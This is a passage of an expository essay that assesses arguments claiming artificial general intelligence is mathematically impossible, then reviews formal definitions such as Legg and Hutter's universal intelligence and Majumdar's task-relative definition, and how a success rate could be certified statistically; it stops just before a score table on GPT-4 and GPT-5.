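Van Rooij and Guest continued to use the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote with others and published in a psychology journal in June 2026. The article presents the theorem as established and does not address Guerzhoy's objection. They write of machine learning as a route to AGI that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". They use the theorem to warn psychologists against replacing human participants with AI systems, and to argue that nobody can automate the search for theories of the mind.

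Some of their advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Radboud University, where van Rooij works, reported their comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. Similarly, an AI system might predict what people do without explaining how they think. This is a good reason not to treat such a system as a theory of the mind, but it doesn't help show that AGI is out of reach. A program that predicted human behavior as well as a tide table predicts the tides would easily solve AI-by-Learning.

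### How much a better definition would help

Van Rooij and colleagues defined most of their terms precisely, including the AI-by-Learning problem, and Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if *D* is arbitrary. But the problem doesn't match the idea of learning to be human-like, just as primitive recursion didn't match the idea of a method. It lacks a description of human behavior that excludes hash functions but includes conversation, and to that extent the failure is one of definition.

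But even with a definition of human-like behavior that everyone accepted, a skeptic might still not know how to prove that machines can't learn it. The proof would have to show that this particular distribution is hard to learn, and a worst-case result is not enough for that. Computer scientists don't know whether problems in NP that are hard in the worst case must also be hard on average. Russell Impagliazzo gave the name Heuristica to an imaginary world where they are hard in the worst case but easy on average, and Hirahara's paper treats ruling out Heuristica as an open problem.

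## Other impossibility arguments and the definitions they rest on

The Ingenia theorem concerns one way of finding a human-like program, learning it from examples of what people do. Other skeptics claim that there is no such program, or that nobody could ever write it. Most of their arguments face the same dilemma. If AGI means a machine that can solve every problem, AGI is easy to prove impossible, but then people lack general intelligence too. If AGI only has to match people, the proof fails unless the skeptic can also show that people do something no computer can.

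### Problems that nobody can solve

If a general intelligence must be able to answer every question that has a definite answer, the halting theorem rules out every computer program. But people don't seem to meet that standard either, since no mathematician yet knows whether a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture will halt.

The no-free-lunch theorems support a similar argument about learning. For example, a lamp with two switches, each either up or down, has four settings. The lamp may be on or off in each setting, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible wirings. A learner sees the lamp in three settings and has to predict the fourth. Exactly two wirings fit what the learner has seen, and they disagree about the fourth setting. If all 16 wirings are equally likely, any prediction has a 50 percent chance of being right, whatever method the learner uses.

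*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the general result that all learning methods perform equally well when every possible problem counts the same. If AGI means learning better than chance across all possible problems, no machine can be an AGI. But an experienced electrician would also do no better than a coin toss over the 16 wirings. She does better in a real house because a lamp with two switches usually changes when someone flips either one. A machine could use the same regularity, and the paper notes that some methods beat others once the problems have more structure.

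Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists more than 40 results about limits on what AI systems, or the people who study them, can do. None of these results proves that AGI is impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy even assume that intelligent behavior is computable, and they use the results to argue about safety. They conclude, for example, that nobody can give a 100 percent guarantee that an AI system is secure.

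### The infinite choice barrier

Max Schlereth's "infinite choice barrier" (2025) is an attempt to turn such limits into a proof that AGI is impossible. By the "universal cognitive competence" that he requires of an AGI, he means performing all cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. Take an infinite set of problems, too varied for any program to list, in which every problem has a best answer.
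2. Take any program that always gives an answer, and measure how far each answer falls short of the best one.
3. However large an error someone names, there is a problem on which the program's error is at least that large.
4. So no algorithm is competent at everything, and AGI is impossible.

Schlereth supports step 3 with Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can determine for every program whether it behaves in a given way, such as always coming close to the best answer. But the theorem doesn't rule out programs that behave that way. It also applies to adding correctly, and programmers have written many programs that add correctly.

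Step 4 would not follow even if step 3 were true, because the definition compares the machine with people, while the theorem compares it with the best possible answer. People sometimes make large errors too, so a machine could make them and still do as well as people on every task. A reader of a programmers' forum told Schlereth that his proof must also apply to natural general intelligence, unless he could say what made the difference.

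Schlereth replied that people have already done what algorithms can't, and his main example is Einstein, who gave up the idea of absolute time. He argues that an algorithm works with a fixed set of symbols and can't produce a concept that the set lacks, so a machine that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at relativity. But Einstein explained relativity in ordinary German and standard mathematical notation. He combined old symbols in a new way, and a computer can do that with only zeros and ones. His achievement shows that a human brain can change the framework of physics, but not that the brain does so without computing.

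Schlereth also thinks that people can decide where an algorithm would go on calculating. He imagines an AI that is asked a delicate question about somebody's weight and keeps finding new considerations of honesty and tact. But a programmer could set a time limit, after which the machine gives its best answer so far. Chess programs have played this way for decades. Schlereth grants that people who decide under such conditions may be wrong, so a machine would not have to be right every time to match them.

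*AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, which he published online as ICBTheory, adds two more barriers. One concerns quantities, possibly including profits from inventions, whose rare values are so extreme that they have no finite average. He concludes that nobody can learn from such data by calculation. But such data can still have a median, with half the results above it and half below, and a few hundred examples are often enough to estimate it well.

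The other barrier concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Most strings have no short description, because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but far fewer short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself. ICBTheory infers that most human problems are impossible to model, because "the shortest description of a problem is the problem". But the counting argument is about all strings, and the strings people care about are unusual. Guerzhoy found the same gap in the Ingenia theorem. If a problem had no pattern, people couldn't generalize from it either.

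*AGI is Impossible [Paper Summary]*, mita's AI-translated summary of Schlereth's first paper, gives a weaker definition, in which an AGI only has to act flexibly and competently in many of the kinds of situations people face. A machine could meet that definition and still fail badly on a few problems, so the theorem would not rule out such a machine.

### From doing any task to learning any task

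The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu's argument in *AGI Is Impossible* (The Hinternet, 2025) uses no mathematics. He took his definition from ChatGPT, which described AGI as a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do," and later changed it in reply to his critics.

Speaking Karakalpak is such a task. About 870,000 people speak it in a province of Uzbekistan, as do others in neighboring regions. In March 2025 ChatGPT was bad at analyzing its sentences, and sometimes gave Turkish examples instead. Smith-Ruiu expected the developers to fix this by 2027, but he thought there would then be a village dialect the system couldn't handle, and after that the private language of a single household. He imagined twins who call cows "bows" to get a reaction from their mother, and lovers who say "cleepy" for "sleepy". Because people use language in these ways too, he concluded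 that nobody could ever have a machine that does everything people do, and that announcing AGI would mean choosing arbitrarily which tasks count.

Ethan McCoy Rogers, a reader of The Hinternet, objected that "a human" is ambiguous. It could mean the machine must do whatever any human anywhere can do, or only what one particular human can do. Nobody meets the first standard, since no human speaks every language. Smith-Ruiu asked which human, and pointed out that it might be someone who speaks only Karakalpak. Rogers guessed that investors would choose a mid-level office worker who speaks a major language. Smith-Ruiu found it deplorable that venture capitalists should decide what counts as a human task, but he had not shown that a machine could never match the office worker.

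In a follow-up for The Hinternet, he wrote that defenders of AGI should require only that a machine be able, in principle, to learn any intellectual task that people do. The machine would then have to learn Karakalpak only when it encountered the language, as a human linguist might. "Alright, fine," he wrote, and asked why AGI's defenders didn't say so consistently.

The argument based on Karakalpak no longer works after this change. Under the first definition, a machine fails if there is a single village dialect it doesn't know, whereas under the second it fails only if it can't learn the dialect from the villagers. Another reader said that a language model couldn't learn the dialect without retraining. Rogers answered that this would show only that language models aren't AGI, which leaves open whether some other machine could be.

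Smith-Ruiu admitted leaving the word "intellectual" out of the definition when he discussed the twins, but he still insisted that people rarely perform purely intellectual tasks. They want recognition, love or revenge, and he thought an account of their actions that leaves out these motives is a poor one. He may well be right about people, but this is a reason to care less about AGI and doesn't make it impossible. He also allowed that a machine might qualify even under the first definition if surveillance and neural implants let it learn every private word as soon as somebody invented it, which he thought would be the worst outcome of all.

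### Gödel's theorem and human insight

Skeptics who accept that AGI only has to match people need a reason to think people can do something computers can't. The philosopher John Lucas offered one in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books in 1989 and 1994. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still lists their argument among the main challenges to the view that the mind is a computer. The argument assumes that an AGI must be able to recognize every arithmetical truth that a human mathematician can. This is a much more reasonable condition than requiring it to solve every problem.

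The argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Take a formal system *F*, which consists of axioms and mechanical rules of proof and covers basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* that is true exactly when *F* can't prove it. If *F* could prove *G*, then *G* would be false, and Gödel showed that *F* would then contradict itself. So if *F* is consistent, it can't prove *G*, which means that *G* is true. The argument against AGI then goes as follows:

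1. Suppose a program can produce exactly the arithmetical truths that a mathematician can see. Then some formal system *F* proves exactly those truths.
2. The mathematician can see that *F* is consistent.
3. She can therefore see that its sentence *G* is true.
4. But *F* can't prove *G*.
5. So she can see a truth that the program can't produce, which contradicts step 1. No program can match her.

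The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made as early as 1960, is that step 2 is unsupported. Gödel proved only that *if* *F* is consistent, *G* is true, and a machine can prove that too, using only *F*. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent, and a system that captured everything she could see to be true would probably be far too complicated for her to check. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, believed his axioms were sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

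Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that what matters is what they can see in principle. But then the standard is an ideal mathematician who corrects every error, and an AGI only has to match real mathematicians. Turing had already explained in a 1947 lecture that the theorems limit a machine that must never be wrong, but not how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make mistakes.

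Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his own theorem, arguing in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that people can never solve. He favored the first possibility but did not claim to have proved it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

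Penrose also needs a physical account of how brains could do something no computer can. He suggested an undiscovered process at the border between quantum theory and gravity, and later worked with the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff on where in nerve cells it might occur. Few physicists or neuroscientists accept the proposal. If it were correct, it would rule out AGI on digital computers, but engineers might still build a machine that used the same process.

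### Whether engineers must model the brain first

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith also call AGI impossible "for mathematical reasons" in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025). Their core argument has not changed since the first edition in 2022. They require an AGI to be at least as intelligent as people, or to cope about as well as people do with the problems in their surroundings, so it doesn't have to solve every problem.

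The AI researcher Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument, which in shortened form is:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. To do that, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
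5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean something like the weather or the stock market. They list seven features of such systems, which Simon (2023), a philosopher, explains in a review of their book. For instance, the system's parts, their functions, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings can all change over time. A supply of energy keeps the system from reaching equilibrium. It is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start may grow into large ones.

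Rapaport thinks that step 4 can mean either that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modeling complex systems or that there can't be one. The conclusion needs the second meaning, but he finds evidence only for the first. Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to the unsolvability of the halting problem, but they offer no proof like Turing's. They often say only that "known" or "existing" mathematics falls short.

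They do argue that new mathematics won't help, because it would have to be a greater advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that anyone would make such an advance. Rapaport answers that prehistoric hunters couldn't have imagined calculus either. The doubts of two great physicists are some evidence that the advance won't happen, but they don't prove it.

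Rapaport's other objection is that they demand too much accuracy. For example, they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, although human drivers crash. They also expect an inadequate model of language to miss puns and respond badly in emergencies, but people sometimes do this too. Rapaport adds that a machine that didn't understand puns might still rule the world.

They replied that they had never required a perfect model. In their view, nobody can model with any accuracy even a parrot finding food in an unfamiliar situation, because mathematics captures only regularities and complex systems are too irregular. This answers part of Rapaport's criticism, but Simon makes the criticism more precisely. Meteorologists can't predict exactly where a particular hurricane will be in three weeks, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly,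 a copy of one person's brain might have to track that person's thoughts, but an AGI only has to be a new example of a generally intelligent system.

Simon also applies the dilemma to coping. People deal with hurricanes mostly by using imperfect computer forecasts. If that counts as coping, imperfect models are good enough for an AGI too. If it doesn't, people can't cope with hurricanes either, and an AGI wouldn't have to cope with them.

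Steps 2 and 3 are also doubtful. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers. Language models are a more recent example. The developers of a language model know every number in it, but they could not have predicted from a mathematical model which questions it would answer well. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that these systems are not intelligent, but the systems do useful work, so engineers can evidently build something useful without first having a model that predicts its behavior.

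Finally, Simon doubts that machines must lack the features of complex systems. A neural network changes during training, sometimes chaotically. In the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation, patterns on a grid evolve in ways that are very hard to predict. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs only mimic some of the output of a complex system. Simon's last example is organoids, clusters of living nerve cells that researchers grow in a laboratory and can program. It is harder to give the same answer about them. If organoids count as machines, some machines are as complex in this sense as brains.

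### The brain as an existence proof

The existence of human beings doesn't show that anybody can build a general intelligence, though many people think it answers all these arguments. *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, an online essay, jokingly ignores the word "artificial" and counts human beings as AGIs. It puts their number at 7,714,576,923 and says that most of them can be hired for less than two dollars an hour.

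The physicist David Deutsch has tried to fill this gap by appealing to the universality of computation. A universal computer can run any program, so it can imitate any other computer. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about physics, that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. He had in mind a quantum computer, but an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one, though perhaps far more slowly. With his principle, the argument becomes:

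1. People are generally intelligent.
2. What people can do depends on physical processes in their brains and bodies.
3. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any such process as accurately as necessary.
4. So there is a possible program that would respond as a generally intelligent person does.

This argument works only if AGI means matching people. It doesn't show that a machine could solve every problem, or that a superintelligence is possible. Someone who agrees with Gopnik that people lack general intelligence will reject step 1. Feser will accept the steps but deny that the program is intelligent, because he thinks a simulation of thinking isn't thinking. John Searle similarly pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Rapaport replies that a simulation can be the real thing when the process it simulates consists of handling information, as he thinks cognition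 does. For a definition based on performance, such as OpenAI's, this dispute doesn't matter, because the simulation would do the same intellectual work.

Step 3 is the physical premise, and the Church-Turing thesis is not enough to establish it, because that thesis is about what a clerk can calculate by following rules and not about everything that happens in a brain. Deutsch argued for his principle from quantum theory, and the known laws of physics seem to allow computers to approximate what brains do. But physicists don't yet have a complete theory that includes gravity, and Penrose looks for his exception there. He accepts steps 1 and 2 and rejects step 3. Schlereth must also reject step 3 if he thinks Einstein's brain was a physical system.

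Chaos is less of a problem for step 3 than it may seem. A simulated brain would soon drift from the original, just as a simulated storm drifts from a real one. But random molecular motion constantly disturbs a real brain, and people still think sensibly. If the simulation's errors were no larger than these disturbances, it should still behave as a healthy brain might.

The argument is weakest against skeptics who deny only that anyone can find the program. Van Rooij and colleagues already accept that a human-like program is possible in principle. Landgrebe and Smith say that people will never know enough to write one, which could be true even if such a program is possible. They also deny that a digital computer could run such a process at all, and Deutsch's principle contradicts only this second claim. The principle also doesn't limit the time and memory the program would need. A human brain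 runs on about 20 watts, so nerve cells can produce general intelligence without vast resources, but a digital computer that simulated those cells might need far more.

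## Mathematical definitions of general intelligence and whether they can be checked

If Deutsch is right, a generally intelligent program is possible, but his argument doesn't help anyone recognize one. Researchers have written exact definitions of general intelligence for that purpose, and the question is whether anybody can apply them to a real machine.

The best-known definition comes from Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they started from informal definitions by psychologists and other experts and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, a dog or a person. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.

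In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins as a reward if the guess is right. The player is the agent and the coin game is the environment. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but an intelligent agent would change its guess if it noticed that the coins were biased. Legg and Hutter use rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a rat or a simple program.

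### A sum over all environments

They then turn the informal definition into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(*π*) | the agent's universal intelligence, a single number |
| *π* | the agent, described by how it acts after every possible history of actions, observations and rewards |
| *μ* | one environment |
| *E* | the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
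| *K*(*μ*) | the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, the reference machine |
| 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) | the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |

Which of two agents earns more reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead. The limit on total reward deals with this problem because, under it, each environment already fixes how much early rewards count compared with later ones.

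There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for *k* = 5. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and so reward people for using Occam's razor.

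An example with three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, the left of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third is chess. The first agent is a simple learner that records how much reward each button has given, the second also records its own last moves, and the third is a program that can only play chess. All the numbers are invented, and the real complexity of chess would be much higher.

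| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Simple learner | Learner with memory | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Switching buttons pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.225 | 0.300 | 0.001 |

Legg and Hutter rank similar agents in the same order. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it is excellent at one complex task and useless at everything else.

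The formula gives a score but doesn't set a threshold for general intelligence. Hutter prefers this because agents can be more or less intelligent and any threshold would be arbitrary. But deciding whether a machine is AGI requires a threshold, and the obvious one is an average person's score. Legg and Hutter don't know what that score is, but they suggest it may not be very high compared with the scores of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for the human senses. A machine might therefore outscore people on this measure and still be unable to do an office job.

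### Why nobody can calculate the score

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. Then another program could use it to go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. That second program might be only 10,000 bits long. But the program would itself be a description of the string, so the string's complexity could not be above a million bits.

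A computer can search for shorter descriptions of an environment, but it can't always tell when it has found the shortest, because some shorter programs will still be running and may never halt. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that calculations can get closer to the true value, but nobody can tell in general how close they are.

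Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and reply that they have offered a definition, not a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would let a program describe it much more briefly. Nobody can check a sequence for every such pattern, so in practice people run statistical tests. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. This is a good reason to keep the definition separate from the test, but it means that people can only estimate a machine's score.

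The weights can also be disputed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, and argues that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. This may be an overstatement, because there are infinitely many complex environments and their tiny weights add up. But no single one of them can add even 1/2¹⁰⁰ to the score. A realistic simulation of running a hospital surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent's skill at it makes no noticeable difference to its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

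### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The complexity of an environment depends on which computer runs the programs. Suppose a reference machine has chess built in, so that describing the game takes only one bit, while describing each of the two button environments takes two bits more than before. The weights become 1/16 and 1/32 for the buttons and 1/2 for chess. The simple learner now scores about 0.056, the learner with memory 0.075, and the chess program 0.5. The chess program has moved from the lowest score to the highest, although none of the agents has changed.

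Mathematicians often ignore the choice of machine because, by the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a program that lets one machine imitate the other. In the toy case, no complexity changes by more than nine bits. Nine bits would hardly matter for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but each bit of change doubles or halves a weight, so a nine-bit change multiplies the weight of chess by 512.

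Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could affect the ranking, but expected it to matter little for very intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved how much it can matter in the worst case. Its main example is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen, weights them by simplicity, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run it, though researchers have built rough approximations that learned tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man without being given the rules.

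The proof goes as follows:

1. Find out which action AIXI takes first.
2. Construct an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight.
4. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

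Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the proof, which relies on contrived machines that Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. They do not show that ordinary agents' scores would differ much between reasonable machines. But nobody has found a satisfactory rule for deciding which machines are natural. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that somebody would then have to choose the standard machine.

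One way to avoid choosing weights would be to look for a machine that dominates people on a whole set of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other if the set includes all computable environments. If one agent does better than another in one environment, the two must act differently after some shared history. Another environment reproduces that history and then rewards only the choice of the agent that did worse in the first. A machine can therefore dominate people only on a limited set of environments, which somebody has to choose.

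### Attempts at a practical test

A test can avoid the problem with *K* by using a measure of complexity that also counts how long a program runs. A short program that takes a million years to run no longer counts as simple, and a computer can calculate the complexity by trying programs within a time limit. José Hernández-Orallo had already done this in his C-test, which asks people or machines to continue sequences of letters. Among the questions Legg and Hutter quote from it, "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with "m". Another, "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", has a complexity of 12 and continues with "g", because it alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g.

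They thought the C-test was the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far led to a usable test. Their main criticism was that test-takers only observe a pattern and never have to act. A test-taker who scores well might still be bad at getting things done.

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to build a test for people, animals, machines and even extraterrestrials, however fast or slow they were. The test uses environments that respond to what the test-taker does, and it adapts to the test-taker's level to avoid wasting time on environments that are far too easy or too hard. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop at any time and still get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

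To get a reliable score from a small sample, they used only environments that react quickly and distinguish better agents from worse ones. They also required the expected scores to be balanced so that the examiner can combine them fairly. They gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had.

According to *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the anYnt project ran from 2009 to 2011. Its members used a version of the test to compare people with Q-learning, a basic method by which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, and proposed a more realistic distribution from which to draw environments. So researchers can build a test in the spirit of Legg and Hutter's definition, but they have to make many choices that the definition was supposed to make unnecessary. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wrote that the test measures general intelligence if the machine that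 generates the environments is unbiased. Leike and Hutter later showed how hard it is to define an unbiased machine.

### AGI relative to a choice of tasks

In January 2026 Majumdar proposed a definition that makes these choices explicit. Under this definition, a claim that a system is AGI must specify a family of tasks, the distribution from which an examiner draws them, a measure of performance, and a budget that covers computing power, memory, training examples, time and tool use.

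The system then has to meet nine conditions. The most basic is breadth, which means the system must have at least a certain probability of reaching a required score on a randomly drawn task. For example, it might have to handle at least 95 percent of the requests that reach an office. It must also learn new tasks within a limited number of attempts, benefit from practice on other tasks, combine its skills, and cope with small changes to a task. The other four conditions are that it can pursue goals, benefits from tools, judges its own chances of success accurately, and rarely breaks the rules it is given.

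Some of these conditions have odd results. For example, tools must improve the system's average score by a fixed amount, so a system that did everything perfectly without them would fail. Because a higher score without tools can count against a system, the dominance argument doesn't apply to this definition.

Majumdar's first theorem is that whether a system is AGI depends on the distribution of tasks. A system that does well on one task and badly on another can pass if the examiner always draws the first and fail if she always draws the second. This is true, but it is equally true of people. Majumdar infers that forecasts of AGI are "category errors" unless they specify which tasks count. A forecaster can do this without a distribution by listing the tasks and requiring success on all of them. Metaculus's questions include such lists, so forecasts about them make sense on Majumdar's terms.

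The second claim is that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from being AGI. The proof adds a task that the system can't do. But if the definition allows a system to fail 5 percent of tasks, one that has never failed before will still pass unless the new task makes up more than 5 percent of the draws. A system that fails 1 percent of tasks stays within the limit after any change that moves less than 4 percent of the probability. The claim therefore holds only for a system already at the limit. Majumdar's proof that no system can be robust against every kind of change has a similar flaw, since it works only if the definition allows no failures.

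The worry is still reasonable, because real changes are often large. If an office buys another company and a third of its requests are now of a new kind, last year's success rate is a poor guide to this year's.

Another theorem concerns transfer, the benefit of practice for new tasks. Majumdar presents it as a limit on how far a system with finite resources can generalize. Under the theorem, a system's average score on *n* practice tasks and its expected score on new ones differ on average by at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* measures how much the trained system reveals about the practice tasks. If *I* is 0.5 and *n* is 100, the difference is at most 0.1. This limits how misleading the practice scores can be, but not how much a system can learn from practice.

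### What Rice's theorem rules out

Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no computable procedure can certify AGI in general. The claim relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 and which Schlereth also used. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on what a program does and not on how it is written.

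Applied to AGI, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose a certifier could correctly decide whether any given program is AGI.
2. Take any program P, and build a program Q that first runs P and then, once P has halted, behaves exactly like some program that is AGI.
3. If P halts, Q is AGI. If P runs forever, Q never does anything, so it isn't.
4. The certifier's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P halts. But no procedure can do that for every P, so there is no such certifier.

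This rules out a certifier that is always right about every possible program, including programs built to defeat it, but there could still be good evidence, or even a proof, about one particular system. A certifier could be reliable without being complete if it returned "yes" only when it found a proof and "don't know" otherwise. Programmers already use such tools to check that software is free of certain errors.

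The proof also depends on unlimited time. In step 3, Q counts as AGI however long P takes to halt, but Majumdar's definition includes a budget. If P runs for a thousand years before it halts, Q fails every task with a one-hour limit. The examiner can find this out without knowing whether P will ever halt, by running Q on each task for an hour and checking the result. For 1,000 tasks, this takes 1,000 hours. Questions about what a program does on finitely many tasks within a fixed time are therefore decidable, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them.

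Undecidability can return when there are infinitely many tasks. Suppose a system given task number *n* first runs another program for *n* steps. If that program has halted by then, the system gives a wrong answer, and otherwise it gives the right one. The system always finishes, but it gets every task right only if the other program never halts.

Even then, a definition that allows some failures is easier to check. If the examiner draws tasks from a fixed distribution over a numbered list, some finite part of the list accounts for 99 percent of the draws. She could in principle run the system on every task in that part and learn its success rate to within one percentage point. She would be unable to decide only if the system's rate were very close to the required one. So Rice's theorem doesn't establish what Majumdar claims for systems with a fixed budget.

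Majumdar also concludes that a system can't certify itself, and that plans for AI systems to design ever better successors are therefore "ill-posed" if they rely on such certification. The same reply applies here, because a system that designs a successor only has to gather good evidence about the program it has built and doesn't need a method that works for every possible program.

### What 59 successes can show

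Running a system on every task would usually take far too long, but an examiner can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose she has fixed the system, the distribution of tasks, the time limit and the rule for what counts as success. She then draws 59 tasks independently from that distribution, and the system succeeds at all of them.

If its true success rate were 95 percent, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 percent, and if the true rate were lower, the chance would be lower too. So either the success rate is above 95 percent, or something happened that had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Statisticians would say that she has 95 percent confidence in a success rate above 95 percent. Fifty-eight successes would not be enough, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 5.1 percent.

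Higher standards require many more tasks:

| Success rate to support, at 95 percent confidence | Successes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Above 90 percent | 29 |
| Above 95 percent | 59 |
| Above 99 percent | 299 |
| Above 99.9 percent | 2,995 |

If the examiner decides in advance to allow one failure, she needs 93 tasks instead of 59 to support a success rate above 95 percent.

This also answers part of another argument by Majumdar, that no finite set of observations can settle whether a system is AGI if the distribution could be anything. The proof relies on a task that the system can't do and that the sample misses. But for that task alone to make the system fail a 95 percent standard, it would have to come up in more than 5 percent of draws, and the chance of missing it 59 times in a row would then be below 5 percent. Majumdar is right about borderline cases, since no practical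 number of tasks would reliably distinguish a success rate of 94.999 percent from one of 95.001 percent, but that difference is unlikely to matter much.

The calculation is easy to misuse. It assumes that the system has not seen the tasks before, that the examiner didn't keep testing until she got a run of 59 successes, and that she reports every attempt. If 20 companies each tested a system with a true success rate of exactly 95 percent, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them got 59 successes in a row. If only that company published its result, readers would wrongly think its system's success rate was above 95 percent.

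The result also applies only to the distribution she drew from. A system with a 96 percent success rate might fail at every task of one kind, such as emergencies, if those tasks made up 4 percent of the draws. In another workplace, where emergencies made up 40 percent of the work, the same system would succeed only 60 percent of the time.

The examiner also needs a set of tasks to sample from. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can do a clerk's job can pick tasks at random from last year's records. If each task takes a few minutes, she could test it on 59 of them in a day. Nobody has such records for "all the intellectual tasks that people do".

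## Test batteries offered as definitions of AGI

Psychologists have spent more than a century building tests that sample human intellectual abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned such tests into a definition that people can apply to a machine. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Other researchers have proposed testing how many people a system outperforms, how efficiently it learns, or whether it can do an ordinary job.

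### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this checkable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by studying which test results tend to correlate. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and each of these into narrower ones.

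The definition covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points. The table shows what the language models GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored.

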